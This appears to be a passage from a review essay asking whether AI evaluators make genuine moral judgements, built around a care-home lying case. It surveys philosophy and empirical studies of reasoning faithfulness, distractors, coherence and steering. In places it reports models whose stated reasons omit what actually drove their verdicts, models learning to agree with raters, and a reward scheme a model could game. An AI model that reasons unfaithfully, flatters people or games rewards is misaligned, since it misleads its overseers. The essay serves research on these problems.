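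A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network still runs a program, since its connection strengths are numbers and someone with enough paper could write out the whole calculation that leads to "wrong". But this changes the meaning of "codifiable". McDowell's claim was that nobody can state moral principles that a person could then apply mechanically. The defender now has to claim that no calculation, even one with billions of numbers that stand for no principle, could produce good moral judgement, and McDowell's claim doesn't support that. A wise nurse may be unable to state the principles behind her judgements, and the same could be true of a network.

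Groff and Symons (2023) defend the stronger claim in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*. They argue that practical wisdom, as Aristotle understood it, is a power that nobody could turn into a program or a set of responses to specified stimuli, and that this applies to machine learning too. They acknowledge that their argument requires a metaphysics in which some powers cannot be reduced to regular sequences of events. The claim would have to hold for human beings as well as machines. Someone who only doubts that there are exceptionless moral rules does not need to accept that metaphysics.

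Véliz has a version of the worry that also applies to systems that are trained rather than given rules. She says that instructions are at best proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. Developers of language models use examples and people's ratings instead of instructions, but a high rating is a proxy too. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model may learn to agree, so developers have good reason to test an evaluator on cases where the answer that pleases people isn't the right one. The objection doesn't show that the evaluator must fail, since parents also teach children with praise and blame, and children sometimes learn more than how to earn praise.

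Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also give an argument that doesn't depend on whether morality can be codified. They allow that a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier, but object that it would not act for the right reasons. Danaher asks us to compare a soldier who understands when it is right to attack but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no grasp of moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 150 more wrong targets than the machine. It is hard to believe that his better reasons make up for that. Purves and his colleagues reply that motives matter in war. We would object to sending a racist who enlisted to kill people he hates, even if he attacked only legitimate targets. They regard the machine's lack of the right reasons as a serious objection to autonomous weapons, though one that a large enough improvement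 in safety could outweigh.

An evaluator that condemned the manager out of prejudice would be like the racist soldier, but testers can check a particular evaluator for that fault. To extend the objection to all evaluators, a critic would have to show that no machine can treat the resident's clear mind as a reason, and that argument would again depend on feeling or on the taking condition.

### A life behind the words

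Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. The paper begins with Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists with extremely high accuracy, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

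Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Yet a man isn't shallow for using an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or for following an engineer's advice about a noisy car. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that ethics is personal. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation for the man, but no one else can resolve Adam's dilemma for him, and any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, whatever the app advised.

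Sparrow also thinks that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who has made a similar decision about her own father, speaks seriously, and knows that others may hold her to her words can "stand behind" them. The same sentence can be profound when she says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could show that it understands what is at stake, and no face or body that could help us tell sincerity from glibness. Sparrow concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, because we could not tell a wise one from a foolish one.

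Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict how he would feel about most moral questions. Adam knew his father better than anyone, but he is too distressed to decide and time is short. Hal offers to help, and Adam accepts, knowing that he alone will be responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin thinks few people would criticise this Adam. That seems right, but the example is better evidence that an AI can be a useful adviser than that it can make moral judgements. Hal predicts what Adam's values support and, as Gogoshin admits, need not have values of its own.

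Gogoshin's other replies bear more directly on the dispute. The first is that someone might rightly take a message on a tea towel seriously while knowing nothing about who put it there. The second is that remorse helps to reform people after they act badly, but a machine could perhaps notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without remorse. Sparrow grants something close to the first point. He says theoretical advice, such as an explanation of a concept or a new way to frame a dilemma, is equally valuable whoever gives it, though it often leaves people unmoved. Much of the care-home answer is advice of this kind.

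The manager might still listen more closely to a nurse who once had to tell her father that he was dying. Sparrow is probably right about that, but the point concerns the speaker's authority. If a teenager with no experience of illness or old age says the manager did wrong, that is still a moral judgement, even if nobody should defer to it.

The claim that we could not tell wise machines from foolish ones is also too strong. The test with forty pairs of cases distinguished an evaluator that responded to relevant facts from one that might as well have been guessing. Sparrow would object that the test measures reliability, and he denies that moral authority is a matter of reliability. Someone choosing between the two evaluators would still have learnt something important about their moral judgement, whether or not we call it that.

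### Caring whether one is right

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith divided intelligence into reckoning, the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, and judgement. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to be appropriate to the situation. According to the notice for a talk he gave in Toronto (Smith 2017, in *Ethics of AI*), a system that only reckons can have ethical consequences, but ethical deliberation requires judgement.

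In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's 2019 book, where he wrote that a system must be able to distinguish appearance from reality and "must care about the difference". A dispassionate scientist who rechecks her instruments because a result looks too good cares in Smith's sense, though this isn't the sympathy that Véliz has in mind. Smith thought that computers represent the world in ways that matter to us but that nothing matters to them. Mitchell believes this is still true. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

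She also points out that language models receive the world as text, in which human writers have already divided it into objects and categories. The care-home description, for example, calls the resident "clear-minded". If the man had dementia, the evaluator's answer might be elegant, but it wouldn't apply to him. A night carer who had made the same mistake would be troubled to learn of it.

Developers can address part of this objection. An evaluator can ask how anyone established that the man was clear-minded, check his records if it has access to them, and withdraw its verdict if they contradict the description. Smith could reply that it does these things only because they matter to the people who built it. The objection would then be that something must be at stake for the evaluator itself, which is not obviously true. We ask a judge to withdraw from a case if she stands to gain or lose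 by it. Smith could answer that she should have no stake in who wins but a strong commitment to getting the case right. That distinction is fair, but he also called judgement a standard to which human thinking should aspire. A bored juror who votes "guilty" so that he can go home falls short of that standard, but he may well believe that the defendant did wrong.

### Stepping back from one's motives

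According to Sparks, moral judgement matters because it lets people step back from their own motives. The daughter in the care-home case wants to spare her father, but she can ask whether sparing him would be good, and her answer can change what she does. Sparks holds that neither animals nor machines that simply pursue a goal can do this.

Sparks develops the point against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them by watching what people do. But majorities have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex, and Sparks says that evil preferences should count for nothing even if everyone shares them. So a machine that was certain what people preferred should still be able to ask whether acting on those preferences would be right. Sparks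 argues that a system trained to predict people's moral judgements would lack this ability too, and might perpetuate the opinions of imperfect people from a particular time and place.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, agree that current systems cannot critically revise their basic values. They compare these systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values on the systems from outside. But as Gogoshin notes, everyone's values come at least partly from outside. We usually ask whether a person endorses her values on reflection, not whether she invented them. Neither Sparks nor Formosa and colleagues think the obstacle is permanent. Sparks sees no reason to call machines that overcome it impossible, and Formosa and colleagues allow that a limited form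 of artificial moral agency might exist without consciousness.

We could look for a modest form of reflective distance in an evaluator. Suppose a developer gives it a rubric that awards full marks to any carer who follows the family's wishes. The evaluator might give the manager 10 out of 10 but add that the rubric is bad because it ignores what the resident wants. That would show some distance from its instructions, though not yet from the habits it acquired in training. A harder test would target one of those habits, such as siding with whoever asks the question. The testers could have the daughter describe the case, then ask the evaluator whether its verdict was influenced by the fact that she was the one asking. If it could detect and correct for that influence without also changing sound verdicts, it would be doing much of what Sparks describes. It would still be relying on other dispositions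 from its training, but the daughter also has to rely on some of her values when she criticises her other values.

### What a moral judgement is

These disputes are hard to settle partly because philosophers disagree about what moral judgements are. As Sparks explains, they resemble beliefs, because we try to get them right, and they also resemble desires, because they move us to change things. On a widely held theory that derives from Hume, no mental state can be both. Philosophers have therefore had to decide which resemblance to take more seriously. Three of their views matter here:

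- cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false;
- expressivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and not beliefs about moral facts;
- motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it.

Cognitivists may accept or reject internalism. An evaluator might have no attitude against deceiving people and no tendency to avoid it. Whether it could still judge that the manager's lie was wrong depends on whether internalism is true.

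| View | What the judgement would be | Can an unmoved evaluator make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism without internalism | A belief that the lie was wrong | Yes, if it has beliefs |
| Cognitivism with internalism | A belief that cannot occur without some motivation | No |
| Expressivism | Disapproval of the lie, or a similar attitude | Probably not, because it disapproves of nothing |

Lacking motivation is different from lacking feelings. If Semler is right that desires need not feel like anything, an evaluator might have the motivation or attitude that the last two rows require without being conscious, but if Véliz is right, it could not. So an expressivist can think that a machine without consciousness makes moral judgements, provided it has something that functions like disapproval.

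An evaluator that only scores transcripts never has a chance to deceive anyone, so it is difficult to tell whether its moral judgements motivate it. But developers often use the same model as an agent. They could have a model condemn the manager, then have it answer residents' questions in a simulated care home and instruct it to hide a diagnosis. A single lie wouldn't prove that the model lacked the motivation, since internalists accept that people often do what they think is wrong when they have a stronger motive. It would be stronger evidence if the model lied whenever anyone asked it to, and never objected or looked for an honest alternative.

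Internalism is controversial. Its opponents point to the amoralist, an imaginary person who knows that lying is wrong and doesn't care at all. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are real examples. Internalists typically answer that the amoralist doesn't really judge lying to be wrong, and uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong.

### Judging and reporting

A historian might say that it was wrong for a Victorian lady to dine alone with a gentleman, and mean only that people at the time thought so. She is reporting a moral opinion, not making a moral judgement. Véliz says psychopaths can do this too, because they know what other people think is right and wrong even though they have no moral conviction themselves. A critic may suspect that an AI evaluator's verdicts are all of this kind, so that "a manager did wrong" means only that people would say the manager did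 wrong.

The way developers build and test these systems encourages the suspicion that nothing moral is going on. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) discusses models designed to give moral verdicts on any text a user enters. Snoswell and colleagues complain that existing tests mainly measure whether a model can match human judgements. A model that did nothing but report people's moral judgements accurately would get full marks on such a test, but it would also have approved of slavery in a society where most people did. As Sparrow remarks, the majority can be wrong about what is ethical.

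Testers can separate the two by asking both questions and varying what people think. Suppose the care home is in a town where 90% of people surveyed approve of lies like the manager's. The testers ask the evaluator what most people there would say and, separately, whether the manager did wrong. They then change the survey so that 90% disapprove, and change nothing else. An evaluator that reports local opinion will change both answers. One that judges should change the first and usually keep the second. It may reasonably give the survey a little weight, but only as possible evidence of whether the resident expected family to hear bad news on their behalf.

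Suppose an evaluator goes through 30 cases like this and changes its report of local opinion in 29 but its own verdict in only 2. Its verdicts are then not reports of local opinion, but they could still be reports of what medical ethicists, its developers or the people who wrote its training data think. The testers can vary some of these opinions too, for example by adding that a national committee of ethicists has approved such lies, but they can't easily vary the opinion of an unnamed group that the evaluator has learnt to imitate.

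An AI evaluator's response to arguments might help show whether it is judging or only reporting what a group thinks. Reporting requires knowing whether an argument has persuaded the group, while judging requires knowing whether the argument is any good. Testers could therefore present a sound objection to a common view about truth-telling and say that ethicists have read it and remain unconvinced. An evaluator that only reports ethicists' opinions would have no reason to change its verdict. One that judges might change it, though it might also take the ethicists' disagreement as a sign that it had missed something.

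Researchers could also look for an internal state that encodes the model's estimate of how many people would disapprove. If they raised or lowered that estimate and the verdict always changed with it, this would be strong evidence that the model was reporting what people think. A weaker effect would be harder to interpret, because sensible people treat widespread disapproval as some evidence that an act is wrong. An internalist would also want to look at conduct. The historian's remark about Victorian ladies has no effect on whom she has dinner with. If a model's verdicts had as little effect on what it did as an agent, they would look more like her remark.

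Someone who agrees with other people's moral views is not necessarily just reporting them. A woman who has lived in one village all her life may share her neighbours' opinion on every moral question and sincerely hold those opinions herself. If her neighbours decided tomorrow that it was fine to lie to the dying, she would think they were wrong.

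## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdicts

The care-home answer gives the resident's clear mind and his direct question as reasons for condemning the manager. Those facts may have produced the verdict, or the evaluator may have reached it some other way and then written reasons to suit it. Someone who holds the output view can leave this open when reading a single answer, but a defender of the process view can't, because an evaluator that would reach the same verdict if the man had dementia is not responding to his clear mind, even if it repeatedly cites that fact. Experiments can settle at least part of this question.

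### How researchers test faithfulness

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. One way to test this is to change something in the input that shouldn't matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention the change. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and they gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that extended the finding to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason before answering.

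The same test works for moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) takes people's accounts of their own dilemmas and, without changing the events, adds a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong or says that friends agree. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, verdicts in that study stayed the same under small changes of wording but flipped when the point of view or the method of asking changed.

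In a care-home version, the manager tells the story herself. An evaluator might condemn her in 92 of 100 runs, but in only 61 of 100 when she adds "I don't think I did anything wrong," which raises approvals from 8 to 39. If all 39 approvals cite the daughter's fears and none mentions the manager's confidence, the stated reasons don't include what caused about 31 of them. Testers need many runs because a model that draws its words at random can give different verdicts on the same input.

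Researchers can also alter the reasoning and leave the question alone. *LIFT* (2025) measures the faithfulness of a single reasoning step by changing it and seeing how far the probability of the original answer falls:

faithfulness of a step = log p(answer, given the original reasoning) − log p(answer, given the altered reasoning)

If changing the step "he is clear-minded" to "he has advanced dementia" lowers the probability of "wrong" from 97% to 60%, the score is log(0.97/0.60), or about 0.48. If the probability falls only to 96%, the score is about 0.01, and the step probably had little effect on the verdict.

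Models often fail to respond fully to such changes. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments on non-moral questions in which researchers inserted false steps into a model's working. The models sometimes overlooked a false step that continued the argument, but they responded more reliably when the step was presented as a correction of something earlier.

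*Why2Speak* (2026) adds a control by comparing a model's complete reasoning with a version that stops early and with neutral filler. If filler works as well as the real reasoning, the model needed the extra words but not their content. The paper also uses probes, like the one in the Othello experiment, to see when a decision becomes detectable inside the model and whether the reason represented there matches the one in the text.

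Even a verdict that depends on the written reasons can have an unmentioned cause. An evaluator that favours whoever is asking might write reasons that support the daughter because she is asking, then approve of the lie because of those reasons. Altering the reasons would change the verdict, so the evaluator would pass that test. Testers therefore need to alter the question as well as the reasoning, because the bias would show only when someone else asks.

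Developers can train models to depend more on their written reasoning, but they have to choose the reward carefully. In one experiment in *Why2Speak*, a correct decision earned 1 point, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. A model could earn that bonus by leaning towards the wrong decision until its last line, while a model that reaches the right decision early and explains it accurately gets nothing extra.

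### High-minded reasons and the choices they support

Kasat and colleagues looked for a mismatch between the reasons models give and the actions they choose. They used a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted moral justifications into six stages. The lowest two appeal to punishment and self-interest, the middle two to other people's expectations and to rules, and the highest two to abstract principles. A carer who won't lie to a resident because she might be sacked is near the bottom, while one who refuses because people have a right to the truth about their own lives is near the top.

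The researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, one of them about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They used three versions of each prompt, one with only the question, one that also told the model to reason step by step, and one that told it to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned each of more than 600 answers to a stage. Average scores from three judge models were close, between 5.35 and 5.47.

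| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learnt to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects. They call this "moral ventriloquism". Their evidence about choices is mixed. Overall, the stage of a justification was fairly closely related to the choice it accompanied (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). But some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers thought fitted Stage 3 or 4. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which were both trained for reasoning.

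If an evaluator wrote that the resident's right to the truth outweighed everything else and then approved of the lie, we could be fairly sure that its stated reasons had not produced its verdict. A mismatch between the stage of its reasons and the stage of its choice is weaker evidence. Kohlberg's stages classify justifications, and people can defend the same choice at almost any stage, as the two carers who refuse to lie show. Assigning a stage to the choice itself therefore requires a further judgement that critics could dispute.

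The models' uniformity can also be interpreted in more than one way. Their average stage ranged only from 5.28 on a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how stable the models' scores were across dilemmas, was above 0.90. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models were using a fixed style of talk, and that a system giving identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

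But the outputs were alike only in their stage. A moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six cases, but use different principles and reach different conclusions. The researchers' version of the correlation also ignores any difference that affects all models equally, so it would have been the same if every model had scored a full stage lower on the stolen-food dilemma.

Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that developers reward models for talking about rights and harm, and that such talk scores at Kohlberg's top stages, so a high score might show only that training worked. As a partial check, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary and, they say, scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. They add that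 proving ventriloquism would require evidence from inside the models.

### Do irrelevant details change the judgement?

Kasat and colleagues didn't vary the facts of a dilemma to find out what the answers depended on. Several other groups have added details that should make no difference, and their results seem to conflict.

In 2025 Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on two sets of 12 cases. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else it would help to know. Almost 600 assessors in each experiment then picked the better of two answers. On the first set, which came from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents at any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better at four. On the second set, new cases that mixed relevant facts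 with irrelevant ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features, while the other three were about as good as people.

The size of the change matters. The researchers expressed each model's performance as a log-odds score, with the human respondents at 0. Claude's score for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35. A score of −0.35 means that assessors would prefer Claude's answer to the human one with probability

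1 / (1 + e^0.35) = 0.41

compared with about 0.53 on the published cases. That is a real decline, but nothing like a collapse. Its cause is also uncertain, because the two experiments used different cases and the new ones had no uncluttered version for comparison. The models may have done well at first partly because they remembered the published cases. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, now says that the set of cases, which he helped to study, was too small.

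Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) based *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* on psychology experiments suggesting that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A model might read about a foul smell, then the word "Later," and then a moral choice. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, since grief might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

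The researchers tested three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters each, and the much more capable GPT-4.1. Unpleasant stories affected Llama 3.2 3B most. In cases with a clearly better option, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them, these stories lowered its average probability of choosing that option by more than 30 percentage points. But all the stories lowered it, including pleasant ones, and no model's drop was much more than 10 points compared with a neutral story. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from having any extra text rather than from the emotion in it.

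Judging other people's conduct is closer to an evaluator's job. When Qwen3-4B was asked whether everyday actions were wrong, its probability of answering "It's wrong" was on average over 20 points higher after an unpleasant story than with no story, and over 15 points higher than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect on this task. The effects were less consistent when models judged longer accounts of real disputes, and the images had much weaker effects than the stories.

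Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and in two models it made the effect larger. Letting them reason first reduced the effect without removing it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B noted that the user's earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put them in a bad mood, and treated this as relevant to what they would do next. The trace may well be faithful, since it mentions the irrelevant detail, but the reasoning is bad because it includes a guess about how an irritated person would behave in the answer to a moral question. A faithful account of bad reasoning is still useful because readers can see what went wrong.

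Lazar's group then ran a much larger test, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 cases, each involving one or two of ten kinds of moral concern, in settings from friendships to public institutions. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history or one of the stories from Shaw's study, asked again, and compared the two lists.

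To compare lists without a human or AI judge, the researchers turned each feature into a vector and measured how closely the vectors aligned. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.61, which served as the baseline. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between its lists with and without the additions stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. A tiny model with half a billion parameters scored at or near the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

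It could still miss a small but decisive one. Imagine that a model lists eight features of the care-home case, one of which is the manager's lie, and that after reading about a foul smell it lists the other seven and omits the lie. If the seven matching features have a similarity of 0.88, and the lie's closest match on the new list has a similarity of 0.60, the average is

(7 × 0.88 + 0.60) / 8 = 0.845

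This is within the eight models' range, even though the feature that should decide the verdict is gone. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also note that a model giving the same generic list for every version of a case would look perfectly stable.

| Study | Models | What researchers measured | Effect of irrelevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
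| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Six leading models of the time | Assessors' preferences between answers | Three models did worse than people at finding relevant features |
| Shaw and colleagues | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Probability of each choice or verdict | Large in some small models, mostly slight in GPT-4.1 |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | Eight recent models, reasoning at high effort | Similarity of lists of relevant features | Number of features often changed, content mostly didn't |

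These results can all be true, because the researchers measured different things in different models. The last two studies come closest to conflicting, since they share some stories, but Shaw and colleagues recorded verdicts from mostly small models, usually without reasoning, while the later study recorded lists of features from strong models that reasoned first. Lazar says that the models "see right through the noise". The evidence supports this for naming the features that matter, but doesn't show how the models then use them. An evaluator could list the lie, the man's clear mind and the daughter's fear every time, and still give the fear more weight after a story about a foul smell.

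An evaluator whose verdict changed while its stated reasons stayed the same would be a clear example of unfaithfulness. To look for one, researchers would have to collect both feature lists and verdicts from the same strong models on the same cases. The small effects found in GPT-4.1 suggest that they might not find much. They should also run each model repeatedly on the clean case to see how much its lists and verdicts vary anyway.

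### Verdicts that should fit together

Lazar gives a reason to look at how an evaluator's judgements fit together across cases. Current models can easily justify any side of a question. But if an evaluator's judgements have to be coherent with one another, its justification in one case should help us predict its verdict in the next, and we can be more confident that the justification describes what produces its verdicts.

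Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one below. An invented ladder might start with a care home that decides everything for its residents and end with one that lets them make all their own decisions. The model chose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, which in this example might include a town getting a new library. It made each choice 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half the trials. A model that prefers the fourth-rung care home to the library should also prefer the fifth-rung care home to the library.

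This gives seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with an alternative. The researchers counted a sequence as coherent only if the rate never fell from one rung to the next. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% would fail because of the dip at the fifth rung. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produced 3,000 sequences. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the sequences passed.

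| Model | Coherent without reasoning | Coherent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one about 97% of the time. They generally agreed that the fifth rung was better than the fourth, but might still choose the fifth less often than the fourth when each was compared with the library. Reasoning helped most models, though GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4.

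The pass rate can be too strict or too lenient. One small dip fails a sequence, even though a smooth rising curve fitted most of the results closely. But a flat sequence passes, so a model that always preferred the library would have win rates of 0% on every rung and count as coherent without responding to the ladder at all. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, whose average win rates were flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. A flat sequence can be reasonable, because even the worst care home on a ladder might matter more than a library, but it is little evidence of whether a model is sensitive to the differences between rungs.

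Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for ladders about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a stable character on matters close to its training examples, and that elsewhere its answers reflect the many conflicting voices in the text it first learnt from. His group has yet to test this. If he is right, an evaluator's stated principles might be a good guide to its verdicts only on familiar cases.

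*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models in three simulated jobs where they had to act or hold back. In one, a technical-support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same moral facts and numbers, and tested each version at five levels of stakes, set here by the price of the upgrade. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

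Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. But the average across the five wordings usually changed sensibly as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. To measure how steadily the average changed, the researchers divided the net change by the total movement, after correcting for chance. If a model acted 20%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 80% of the time at the five levels, the net change would be 60 points and the total movement 80 points (20 + 10 + 30 + 20), for a score of 0.75 before the correction. Only 5 of the 27 model-scenario combinations scored below 0.9.

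This result looks more favourable than the one from the ladders, but averaging over five wordings hides much of the disorder. A model can respond to both the price and the phrasing, in which case an explanation that mentions only the price is incomplete at best. Three scenarios are too few to show how common this is. The models were also choosing their own actions, and they may respond differently when judging a care-home manager.

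The researchers also changed the facts so that everyone involved, including those in authority, favoured the same option. In a scenario about a financial service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always told the customer how the company used personal data, which made it look perfectly consistent. But it still did so when the legal team said that its internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online, which removed the reasons for telling them. An evaluator that behaved like this could be entirely consistent and cite honesty in every case without responding to the reasons that make honesty appropriate.

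*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* offers two explanations for the instability. A model may have a stable moral outlook that irrelevant wording sometimes distorts, or it may have no outlook beyond its responses to particular wordings. The experiments fit both explanations, and telling which is right probably requires examining the model's internal workings. If there is a stable outlook, training the model to give the same verdict on reworded cases could bring it out. Otherwise, according to the paper, such training can't solve the problem and developers will have to rely on controlling how they use the model.

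### Changing what is inside the model

As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Researchers can often find a direction in this activity that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing the activity for texts about harm with the activity for other texts. They can then add that direction while the model is working and see what happens, a method called steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

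h' = h + αv

where h is the model's activity at some point, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If pushing along the direction for harm makes the model condemn more acts, and pushing the other way makes it condemn fewer, the direction can influence the verdict.

Shaw and colleagues cite research by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found internal representations of emotions in a language model and evidence that some, such as desperation, may push the model towards unethical actions. This might help explain how an unpleasant story can affect a moral choice, although nobody has yet shown that the stories affect choices in this way.

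*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports a direction in a Qwen model associated with rule-based and consequence-based judgements. Steering the model along it changed the log-odds between two verdicts by 1.7 on average, enough to turn an even split into about 85 to 15. Steering equally strongly in two random directions changed them by 0.6 and 0.8, enough for a split of roughly 67 to 33. The chosen direction therefore had more than twice the effect of a random one, but a fair amount of the change came from disturbing the model in any direction. Rewriting the question in terms of rules instead of consequences had about as much effect as steering along the chosen direction. This suggests that the direction carries information about how the question is framed, which may be different from a moral principle that the model applies.

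Naming the direction correctly is harder. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested directions named after rival ethical frameworks in three models with public weights. If a direction represents the framework it is named after, pushing along it should favour that framework over its rival, but the directions turned out to be interchangeable. A direction named after one theory can make a model's answers sound more ethical in general, so researchers who measured only that theory would mistakenly think they had found a direction specific to it.

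Liga and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of 14 models. They identified one direction for whether a model's stance on something is favourable or unfavourable, and another for whether the matter is a moral one. Adding the stance direction raised the models' evaluations of moral and non-moral items alike, typically by 70% to 150% of the normal gap between the better and worse item in a pair. When the researchers asked what kind of standard applied, adding the moral direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. But when they asked for a judgement, it mostly made the models more negative about everything, moral or not.

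So the verdict "wrong" seems to depend partly on a general mechanism for approval and disapproval. Whether the stated reasons are faithful depends on what triggers that mechanism. If the resident's clear mind and the lie cause the evaluator's negative stance toward the manager, its stated reasons may be accurate, even though the same mechanism would also produce disapproval of a badly cooked meal. Steering the stance directly can't show whether those facts cause it, because steering skips the step from the facts to the stance.

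A more informative experiment would target one of the stated reasons. Researchers could find the activity in the evaluator that represents the resident as clear-minded and replace it with the activity from an otherwise identical case in which he has advanced dementia, without changing the text the evaluator reads. For comparison, they could make a random change of the same size and, separately, swap in the activity for a different surname. If only the first change makes the evaluator less likely to condemn the manager, that would be good evidence that its verdict depends on how it represents the resident's mind.

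The evaluator's explanation after the swap would matter just as much. If it wrote that the man could no longer understand his diagnosis, its reasons would have changed along with its verdict. If it approved of the manager's lie but still wrote that the man was clear-minded and entitled to the truth, its reasons would have another source, perhaps the text itself. Researchers would have to repeat the test with other facts and many other cases before trusting the evaluator's explanations in general.

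Passing would not satisfy everyone who holds the process view, because the imagined evaluator that only predicts what medical ethicists would write would also pass. It too uses the fact that the man's mind is clear to reach its verdict. To distinguish it from an evaluator that treats this fact as a reason, researchers would have to find out whether the fact affects the verdict only through a prediction about the ethicists.

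## How good the evaluations are

Someone who holds the output view can set aside doubts about what produces an evaluator's verdicts only if the evaluations are good. Researchers have tested their quality by scoring models' answers against experts' criteria and by asking readers which answers they prefer. Models have done well with readers, but their scores against experts' criteria depend heavily on how the researchers set and marked the test.

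### Marking against experts' criteria

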